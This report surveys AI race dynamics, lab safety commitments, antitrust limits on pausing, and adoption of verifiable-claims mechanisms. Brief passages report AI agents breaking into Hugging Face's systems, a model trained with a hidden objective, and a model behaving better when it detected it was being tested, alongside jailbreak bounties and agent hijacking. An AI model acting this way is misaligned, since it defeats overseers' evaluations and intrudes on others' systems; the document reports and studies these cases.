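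In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that firms put more of their resources into speed and less into safety when they have more competitors. With enough rivals, they keep racing even if they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, this is because a catastrophe would hurt them even if they stayed out of the race, so they might as well try to win. A firm that convincingly promises to slow down can get its rivals to slow down as well.

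Gan (2026) was less hopeful about such promises. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, he found that rivals slow down only part of the way. His model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on how much compute each could use to make AI more capable would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. These numbers are illustrative, not predictions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of competition until the companies in his model chose to race at that speed.

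There is little direct evidence about how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a two-person game in which an unsafe move took them 1.5 steps forward and a safe move took them one. Unsafe moves also raised the risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

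The experiment did not support the researchers' original predictions. People played much the same way at 60% as at 90%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that an opponent's unsafe move nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe move in the next round. This fits the idea of a race to the bottom, but a new experiment would need to confirm it. The evidence that falling behind made people less careful was weaker and statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. A few rounds of a game also do not show how a company with lawyers, investors and a safety team would behave.

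### Can talk of a race start one?

Some researchers worry that describing AI development as a race makes it more like one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the dangers of race rhetoric separately from those of an actual race, and looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. Askell and colleagues also warned that adversarial language could become self-fulfilling, and that even treating companies as purely profit-driven, as their own paper did, could contribute to the problem.

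This objection doesn't matter in the first version of the example, where c is 10, because the company cuts corners whatever it expects its rival to do. Once c has fallen to 6, the company will be careful if it thinks there is a 70% chance that its rival will be, but not if somebody persuades it that the chance is only 50%. Alarming talk is therefore most harmful where building trust would do the most good. Keeping quiet would not solve the problem, though, because companies can't agree on standards without discussing why they need them.

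The more common objection today concerns the supposed race between the United States and China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American officials and companies use that race as an argument against regulation, and quotes Senator Ted Cruz's view that America should beat China through innovation instead of European-style rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that opponents of California's SB 1047 warned that the bill would let China take the lead. It adds that China's main national plan for AI focuses on spreading the technology through the economy and never mentions AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked on the research behind the article, calls the idea of a race towards decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction".

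Even if the Chinese government is not racing towards AGI, American companies may still be racing each other. The 2019 paper examined this competition between companies and, unlike the politicians, treated it as a reason for stronger safety standards. But politicians who fear losing to China could weaken the regulation that is supposed to stop companies cutting corners. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might even accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

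OpenAI has also warned of competition from China. In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to match it, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. In its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal.

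## Have AI companies cooperated on safety as the researchers proposed?

AI companies have cooperated on safety mostly where they had to give up little. They share some research, publish safety policies and have tested one another's models, but they have also hurried products to market and written policies that let them relax their safeguards if a rival releases something dangerous. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said the industry should slow down, and within a week four consumers sued the two companies over those statements. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield were largely right about the problem in 2019, but there is little evidence that their paper led to any of the remedies.

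### The assist clause

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if another project shared its values, took safety seriously and was close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

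The clause is meant to make losing the race less painful. In the Oxford model from 2013, a lead of 0.3 over a rival with the highest enmity leaves a 70% chance of disaster. With the same lead over a rival whose enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can take every precaution and the chance falls to zero. OpenAI was in effect promising to be that second kind of rival. The clause also gave other projects a reason to be careful, since OpenAI would help only a safety-conscious one.

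But the leader has to believe OpenAI's promise. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival has the right values and is close enough to AGI, and a company with investors to repay has strong reasons to decide that the rival doesn't meet those conditions.

The clause formally survived OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's new for-profit company must publish the Charter, described there as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. This is a weaker obligation than having to follow the Charter. OpenAI must also notify the state before changing the company's mission, but the memorandum has no such rule for the Charter. On safety and security matters, however, the company's board may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, so directors who wanted to honour the clause might have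 a legal defence.

The clause was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but Altman (2026) had left it out of *Our principles*, a new statement published that April. He expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, which is a promise to collaborate but not to stop competing. He also promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but did not explain what had happened to the clause.

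FeedBagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarises a public call for OpenAI to honour its Charter and surrender the AGI race, on the grounds that Anthropic puts safety first in a way that OpenAI does not. OpenAI is not known to have replied.

The trigger is arguably close. *An Open Letter*, Not For Private Gain's protest against the restructuring, reports Altman as saying that AGI will probably arrive during the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029. Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race. But OpenAI greeted its own GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", and if it believes that AGI has arrived, then in its view no rival can get there first.

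In November 2023, just after dismissing Sam Altman, OpenAI's board asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about merging the two companies. Amodei declined, and Altman returned within days. The proposal was the closest OpenAI has come to the commitment in its charter to assist a rival project under certain conditions, though the directors did not publicly cite that clause.

### The four strategies in practice

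The 2019 paper's first recommendation was to spread accurate beliefs, including the knowledge that rivals share one's concerns. Companies have done this publicly. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July 2026 senior staff at several companies signed another, acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asking the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, as Vanderpool (2026) reported. The companies were still racing by then, although everybody in the industry knew that the others were worried too.

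Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the main industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum launched a safety research fund of just over $10 million, about what Carey thought DeepMind had spent on AlphaGo Zero. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about security flaws, threats and worrying capabilities in their models.

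OpenAI and Anthropic tried something more demanding that summer. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, and both published their findings. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Claude or better. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more and got more wrong.

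The exchange could not delay a launch, because the models were already public. A few weeks before the results came out, Anthropic had also cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking the terms of service, though Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests. The joint cryptography statement of December 2026 went a little further, since both companies held back findings that either could have published for the credit.

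**Openness to oversight.** At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and say which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

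This is close to the cooperation proposed in the 2019 paper, except that each company chooses its own limit. By March 2025, 12 companies had published frameworks, according to the evaluation group METR. Compliance is hard to enforce. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro that month but published its safety details only weeks later, and 60 British politicians accused it of breaking its commitments. Google said it was meeting them.

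Amodei's "race to the top" is the most developed theory of how companies can reward one another's good behaviour. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Almost without fail, he says, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If so, talented staff reward companies for safety in a way that customers don't, because customers cannot judge how safe a model is. But Amodei admits that this approach works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

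Governments have also relied mostly on promises. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Askell and colleagues had suspected that self-regulation needs the backing of a regulator that can punish.

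### Evidence of a race

The clearest episode began in November 2022, when, according to the New York Times, OpenAI's leaders worried that a rival would release a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready and told staff to prepare one based on an older model. OpenAI launched it as ChatGPT about two weeks later. Google's managers declared a "code red". In a presentation that the newspaper saw, Google proposed a "green lane" to approve AI products faster and said it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said he wanted people to know that his company had made Google dance.

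Anthropic had a version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but did not release it then, partly because it feared starting a race. It released Claude in March 2023, after the race had begun. This outcome corresponds to entry b in the 2019 paper's table, the result for a careful company whose rival is not careful. In October 2023 Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, co-wrote a paper that praised Anthropic for the delay and said ChatGPT seemed to have spurred "frantic corner-cutting" elsewhere. Altman complained to her about the paper, and their dispute contributed to the board crisis a month later.

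Several reports since then describe shorter testing. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into a week to meet a May launch date, and had invited staff to the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers now had days to assess a new model, while one had been given six months to test GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient, which may be true but does not explain why testers said they needed longer.

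Rivalry also affects companies that set out to resist it. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without the contest between the two companies. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before leaving in 2026, writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that the company first doubted whether it should advance AI's capabilities at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing ahead as desirable. He argues that people who believe their company is the most responsible one have an altruistic reason to keep it in front, so they find it easier to compromise on safety. He was disturbed by how much it took to justify any decision that risked falling behind.

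The 2019 game leaves out this mechanism, since it assumed that companies cared only about profit and that other motives would usually favour caution. Zarkesh's account is one former employee's impression, and Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. OpenAI's delays and its cancelled model in 2026 also show that competitive pressure does not always determine what companies do.

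### Rules that depend on rivals

Several safety frameworks let companies loosen their requirements in response to competitors, although the frameworks are supposed to stop companies from cutting corners under pressure. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

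Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar exception from October 2024. If a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because it would add little to the total risk. It would then also press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to stop training a model if it could not show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Google DeepMind likewise wrote in its February 2025 framework that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

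These exceptions are partly reasonable. A company can adopt strict rules more easily if it knows it won't have to keep them while a careless rival takes its customers. In the 2019 paper's terms, the exceptions lower the company's exposure. The argument about small additional risk also works fairly well for misuse. If one model will already help anybody build a weapon, a second company protects few people by refusing.

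It works badly for accidents, because each dangerous system adds its own risk. If two systems each had an independent 5% chance of escaping control and causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be almost 10%. And if every framework has such an exception, one reckless release could lower standards throughout the industry. The newer clauses let a company become less careful when a rival is careless, whereas the assist clause had asked OpenAI to stop competing when a rival made progress, at least if the rival was careful.

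### Calls to slow down

By the summer of 2026, both companies were discussing the problem as the 2019 paper had described it. In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" and proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

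He argued for acting now because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He wanted enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm it, not a halt to training.

Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators (quoted in Reece 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei was proposing legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself.

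Some observers doubted the motives behind the proposal. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, saw a commercial motive, since an expensive race to build the biggest models may not appeal to investors. Karpf agreed with Amodei about the race to the bottom but objected to letting the industry police itself, particularly when the leading company proposed it. A slowdown does tend to protect the leader, but a company that was only pretending to be worried would find it awkward to give evaluators inside access.

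Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some thought training should stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back. Neither company committed to a date or a limit in its response.

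### What antitrust law permits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but they treat a few kinds as illegal in themselves, whatever the excuse. An agreement to limit output is one of these. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains why a pause in AI development could count as one:

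| Arrangement | Legal position, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| One company pauses on its own | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back the others |
| Competitors formally agree to pause | A court might find it illegal without considering the reasons |
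| Congress orders companies to pause | Mostly safe, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The firm commitments, checks and penalties for cheating that make a pause effective are also good evidence of an agreement. Safety may not be an adequate defence even if a court weighs the benefits. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about a catastrophic risk, but expects the prospect of years in court and triple damages to deter companies. Sharing safety research is much less risky than agreeing on when to release products, and companies are allowed to lobby together for a law.

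Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), Altman said two days later that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

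The plaintiffs still have to show that there was an agreement, not just that several executives had the same opinion. But the case shows a difficulty with the first strategy in the 2019 paper, in which Askell and colleagues wanted companies to announce their shared concerns so that each could trust the others to be careful. The plaintiffs are using such announcements as evidence of collusion.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and argues that safety talks can go ahead without one. Felstead also opposes a general exemption, but wants clearer official guidance and a narrow mechanism for safety agreements. An American exemption would not settle the matter elsewhere. Constantin (2026) writes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Europe has "nobody to ask" for one.

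### Links to the 2019 paper

The paper is still cited in the debate about pausing, where Felstead quotes its definition of a collective action problem. It had already addressed his subject by distinguishing harmful collusion from cooperation on safety, and a footnote mentioned forthcoming work by O'Keefe on how the AI industry could regulate itself without breaking antitrust law.

Askell moved to Anthropic, as did Clark, who had helped write OpenAI's summary of the paper, and they may well have taken the argument with them. But "race to the bottom" was a common phrase long before 2019, and the assist clause cannot have come from the paper, because the paper cited it as an existing example. No other leading AI company is known to have copied the clause.

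The joint commitments have more direct sources than the researchers' proposals. The safety frameworks promised in Seoul followed the model of Anthropic's 2023 policy, which drew on work by the group that became METR. The Frontier Model Forum owed more to government pressure. Its four founders announced it in July 2023, five days after promising the White House that they would set up or join such a body.

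## What did the verifiable-claims report propose, and what was adopted?

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 57 co-authors proposed ten ways to help outsiders check AI developers' claims. Red teaming has been the most widely adopted. The leading companies do it routinely, and EU law requires it for the most powerful models. Governments also now pay for some academic computing. Most of the other proposals have been only partly adopted, and companies have become more secretive about how much compute they use. The report probably caused little of this, because nearly every mechanism had earlier precedents or was already being promoted by others.

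### From principles to claims

The report grew out of a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019, where 35 people from companies, universities and civil society groups discussed trust in AI development. By the time it came out, more than 80 organisations had published ethical principles for AI. Brundage and colleagues welcomed these principles but pointed out that they are not binding and that outsiders can rarely tell whether a company follows them. They argued that airline passengers trust a manufacturer because of the technology, laws and institutions that keep planes safe, not because of its publicity about safety. Haydn Belfield, a lead author, told the Financial Times that "we wanted to know how to tell if these are really true", according to the Cambridge research centre CSER.

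*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood of being true people can assess with evidence and arguments, even if they can't prove it with certainty.

"User data is kept private" is too vague to test. A company could instead promise differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect what a system reveals:

P(output with one person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(same output if that person's data were different)

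This must hold for every possible output, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. Brundage and colleagues illustrated the idea with a survey in which each person flips a coin. On heads they answer honestly, and on tails they flip again and let the coin choose their answer. People whose honest answer is yes will say yes 75% of the time, and people whose honest answer is no will say yes 25% of the time. A yes is therefore three times as likely from one group as from the other, which makes ε equal to ln 3, or about 1.1. Nobody can be sure what any individual really thinks, but the researchers can still work out the overall result. If 40% of the replies are yes:

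0.40 = 0.5 × true share + 0.25, so the true share is 30%

An auditor can check this promise by examining the procedure, but the promise is narrower than what most people mean by privacy. For example, a study showing that smoking causes cancer reveals something about every smoker, including those who took no part in it.

For broader claims, such as that a system is safe, the report drew on a method from the nuclear and aviation industries. The developer splits the main claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each, and explains why the evidence supports the claim. Britain's AI Security Institute began working on such "safety cases" for advanced AI in 2024, though engineers in other industries had used them for decades.

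The promises that AI companies made to the White House from 2023 onwards show how hard it is to check vague commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had to turn eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions before they could score 16 companies. They then looked for evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Outsiders often couldn't tell whether a low score meant that a company had broken its promise or just that it hadn't published any evidence.

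The authors also hoped that verification would reduce competitive pressure, by giving each company better grounds for trusting its rivals to be careful.

### The ten mechanisms

The report divided its proposals into three groups:

- Institutions: third-party auditing, red teaming, bias and safety bounties, and sharing of AI incidents.
- Software: audit trails, interpretability, and privacy-preserving machine learning.
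- Hardware: secure hardware, high-precision compute measurement, and computing power for academics.

Auditing has had a long history since 2020, so the table leaves it out. It sorts the other nine proposals by how far companies and governments had adopted them by December 2026. "Widely" means most of the relevant leading companies or governments have adopted the proposal, "partly" means adoption is patchy or incomplete, and "hardly" means there are only isolated examples.

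| Mechanism | Adoption | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Widely | Routine at leading companies and compulsory in the EU for the most powerful models |
| Computing for academics | Widely | Public programmes in the United States and Britain |
| Incident sharing | Partly | Public databases and new legal duties, but little coordination |
| Bias and safety bounties | Partly | OpenAI and Anthropic pay for safety flaws; bias bounties are rare |
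| Audit trails | Partly | In the EU AI Act, but technical standards are late |
| Interpretability | Partly | Some companies use it in safety tests |
| Privacy-preserving learning | Partly | Good tools, but little known use in leading language models |
| Secure hardware | Partly | Built into major AI chips, but no international agreement relies on it |
| Compute measurement | Hardly | A few detailed accounts, mostly from outside the leading companies |

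In December 2021 some of the report's authors published an update in the journal Science, *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021). It covered auditing, the other institutional mechanisms and the software mechanisms, but left out all three hardware proposals.

### Red teaming

Developers often fail to anticipate how their systems could go wrong or how people could abuse them. Brundage and colleagues recommended that developers run red-teaming exercises and share their methods. They also suggested a community of red teamers from different organisations, which would help small companies share the cost. But they warned that developers who all tested in the same way might miss the same flaws and overestimate how safe their systems were.

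Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test it. That July, red teaming came first on the list of commitments that AI companies made to the White House. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of models with systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial testing, which includes red teaming. Members of the public can also do red teaming. In October 2026, the security company Gray Swan offered $300,000 in prizes for getting around the safeguards on leading companies' models (Kahn, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, 2026).

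Red teaming is less common, or at least less visible, outside the leading companies. Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies on whether they used internal testers, used external testers, and covered the promised range of risks. The average score for red teaming was only 35%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores overall.

The quality of the testing also varies. In a 2024 paper, Michael Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found that AI companies used "red teaming" for very different activities and often left unclear what they had tested. They warned that red teaming could become "security theater". It is easy to verify that a company has a red team, but having one is little evidence that its model is safe.

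Red teaming had older roots in computer security and was already spreading in AI when the report came out. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, and the report noted that more and more companies had them. Logan Graham, who co-wrote the report, later led Anthropic's red team, but AI companies would almost certainly have adopted red teaming without the report.

### Bias and safety bounties

Software companies have long paid "bug bounties" to outsiders who report security flaws. People who found that an AI system was biased or unsafe usually had no such reward, so they often went to journalists or complained on social media. Brundage and colleagues recommended that developers try offering bounties for bias and safety problems too. Companies would have to set payments for flaws of different severity, check the reports and decide when to publish them. Brundage and colleagues thought it could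 be worth paying for a flaw that nobody yet knew how to fix, because users would benefit from the warning.

Twitter ran the first bias bounty in 2021, after users complained that its photo-cropping software was racially biased. The company gave participants the code and one week to find harms that its own researchers had missed, and split $7,000 among five winners. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) found only five such programmes up to November 2024, all run by American organisations. The largest fixed prize pool was $24,000, from the US Department of Defense. The winner of that contest found that a language model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men.

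Twitter was still the only company known to have run a bias bounty on its own AI tool. The research firm Forrester had predicted that many major companies would offer such programmes in 2022. They didn't, and AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, suggested this was because the people harmed by bias are often not paying customers and regulators put little pressure on companies to find it. A company that looks for bias may also discover that it has to rebuild or withdraw its product.

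Setting the prices is also difficult. Twitter gave more points for harms that affected more people. The Algorithmic Justice League, an American group that campaigns against AI bias, objected that this discouraged people from looking for harms to small minorities. In a later proposal by Globus-Harris and colleagues, described by Kucenko and colleagues, participants identify a group for which a model performs badly and submit a better model for that group. This proposal has the same weakness, because the payment can depend on the size of the group as well as the size of the improvement. Cutting the error rate from 20% to 10% for a group that makes up 10% of users lowers the overall error rate by one percentage point, but the same cut for a group that makes up 1% lowers it by only a tenth of a point. A participant who helped the smaller group would therefore earn much less, even though its members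 benefit just as much.

Safety bounties have done better. Anthropic began offering up to $15,000 in 2024 for "universal jailbreaks", methods that reliably get around a model's safeguards on many dangerous subjects. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems that are not ordinary security flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it covers cases such as outsiders planting instructions that hijack an AI agent. That July OpenAI (2026) turned its bounty for biological risks into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. A private programme can make a model safer, but outsiders learn less from it about whether the company's claims are true.

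Companies still pay the most for reports of security flaws. According to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026), OpenAI rewarded 409 security reports between April 2023 and March 2026 and now pays up to $172,000 for one. That maximum is about seven times the Department of Defense's entire prize pool for finding bias.

Kucenko and colleagues cite the 2020 report as part of the small literature on bias bounties, but trace the idea to two articles from 2018. JB Rubinovitz, who later co-wrote the report, was already writing about the idea that year. The report therefore helped to spread an existing idea, and companies adopted the half of it closest to computer security.

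### Sharing AI incidents

A company that reveals a failure of its AI system risks its reputation, while everyone else benefits from the lesson. Brundage and colleagues proposed to ease this collective action problem by making disclosure less risky. Companies could report incidents to a trusted third party, which would remove identifying details before adding them to a shared database. Researchers would then look for patterns. The report recommended that developers share more incidents and commit publicly to doing so routinely.

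The Partnership on AI was already building the AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in November 2020. Its founder, Sean McGregor, modeled it on aviation. The database has relied mainly on news reports, so it records failures that somebody has already noticed. Stanford's *AI Index* counted 233 incidents from it for 2024, 56% more than the year before, but some of the increase probably reflects wider use of AI and more attention from journalists.

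Lawmakers have since made some reporting compulsory, including in the EU AI Act. Under California's SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 2027 the state must publish an anonymised yearly summary, which is close to what the 2020 report proposed.

There is still no well-organised system for voluntary reports. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. One form had 53 fields and another had seven. Only three systems let people report anonymously, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Anyone who found a flaw affecting several companies' models usually had to report it to each company separately. With help from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, Longpre and colleagues built a tool that can send one report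 to several recipients. Incident sharing counts as only partly adopted mainly because they still needed to build this tool six years after the verifiable-claims report.

### Audit trails

Brundage and colleagues wanted AI systems to have the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, a log of how a system was designed, trained and tested and what it did in use. Without such records, an auditor may have to rely on the developer's account. Much of the information already existed, including changes to the code and the model's outputs, but nobody had agreed on what to keep. The report recommended that standards bodies work with industry and academia on record-keeping requirements for safety-critical AI, and publish the standards free of charge.

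The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to record events automatically. Companies must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features must also record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, and who checked the result. The Act leaves much of the technical detail to European standards bodies, which missed their original deadline. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

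In 2020, the newsletter *Dynamically Typed* argued that nobody could sensibly define audit trails for AI as a whole, because self-driving cars and social media moderation need very different records. The EU has since set general duties for all high-risk systems and left the harder details until later.

Avin and colleagues pointed out that the EU's 2021 proposal for the AI Act included audit trails, incident sharing and third-party auditors. They did not say that the report was the reason. It can't have been the original reason for including audit trails, because the Commission had already listed record-keeping as a possible requirement in a white paper published in February 2020, two months before the report.

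### Interpretability

Even a neural network's developers may not know why it gave a particular answer. Interpretability researchers try to find out, for example by identifying which patterns inside the network correspond to which concepts. Brundage and colleagues recommended that companies and funders support this research, particularly where it could help with risk assessment and auditing. They wanted explanations that people could understand and that accurately described what the model was doing. A clear but false explanation might be worse than none, because it would create unjustified trust.

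Interpretability research has grown quickly, and some of it now contributes to safety tests. In March 2025 Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using interpretability along with other methods. The fourth failed, but it could only talk to the model and had no access to its internal workings or training data. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, Anthropic's researchers looked for internal signals that the model was detecting that it was being tested. When they suppressed those signals, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test.

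This is what the report had aimed for, since tests of behaviour alone would have made the model look safer than it was. But the methods are still unreliable. Also in March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that a popular technique for finding concepts inside models was worse than a simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and they reduced their work on the technique. No major AI law requires developers to look inside their models in this way.

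The report's recommendation on interpretability came from a field that was already growing. Chris Olah, one of the field's best-known researchers, had published influential work before he attended the 2019 workshop, and the report cites it. He later co-founded Anthropic.

### Privacy-preserving machine learning

AI developers often train models on personal data, and a model can sometimes reproduce what it has seen. The report described three kinds of protection:

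- Federated learning keeps the raw data on people's own devices. Each device works out an adjustment to the model and sends only that to the developer.
- Differential privacy adds random noise, like the coin flips in the survey, so that the model reveals little about any one person.
- Encrypted computation lets a computer work on data without being able to read it, but takes much more computing.

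These methods solve different problems. A model trained with federated learning alone, for example, may still reveal something about the data. Brundage and colleagues thought that few developers had the skills to use these methods and that nobody could easily compare them. They recommended shared tools with common measures of performance.

Avin and colleagues noted that several free tools existed by 2021, including Opacus, an add-on for a widely used machine learning program. In March 2025 the US standards agency NIST addressed the lack of common standards by publishing guidelines for evaluating promises of differential privacy. President Biden had requested the guidelines in a 2023 executive order.

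Language models show why adoption of differential privacy has been limited. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy. Its ε was at most 2, so changing one training example could make any output at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from a tiny chance of failure. The guarantee applied to single passages of text rather than to people, so someone whose details appeared in many passages had less protection. The model performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier, such as GPT-2. A company competing to build the best chatbot has little reason to accept such a large loss of performance.

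The main techniques all predate the report. Cryptographers developed differential privacy in 2006, and Google introduced federated learning about a decade later.

### Secure hardware

Software can't fully protect a model from somebody who controls the computer it runs on. A secure enclave is an isolated part of a chip whose contents the rest of the computer cannot read or alter. The chip can also use a secret key to sign a statement of which program is running, which lets a remote customer check it. In 2020 enclaves were common in ordinary processors but not in specialised AI chips. Using one made training slightly slower and the finished network slightly less accurate. In one test, each pass through the data took 12.9 minutes instead of 12.3, and accuracy was 90.8% instead of 92.4%. Brundage and colleagues recommended that industry and academia develop security features for AI chips, or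 agree on how to use the existing ones.

Nvidia added such features to its H100 chip, announced in 2022. Apple went further in 2024 with Private Cloud Compute, a service for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. The phone sends data only to servers running software that Apple has listed publicly, and outside researchers can inspect that software, which makes Apple's privacy promise much easier to verify. OpenAI also called for stronger protection in May 2024, including chips that would decrypt a model's weights only after proving that they were authorised to run it.

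In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat Intel's and AMD's enclaves, and undermine Nvidia's, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. This is a serious weakness if the data centre's owner is the one trying to cheat.

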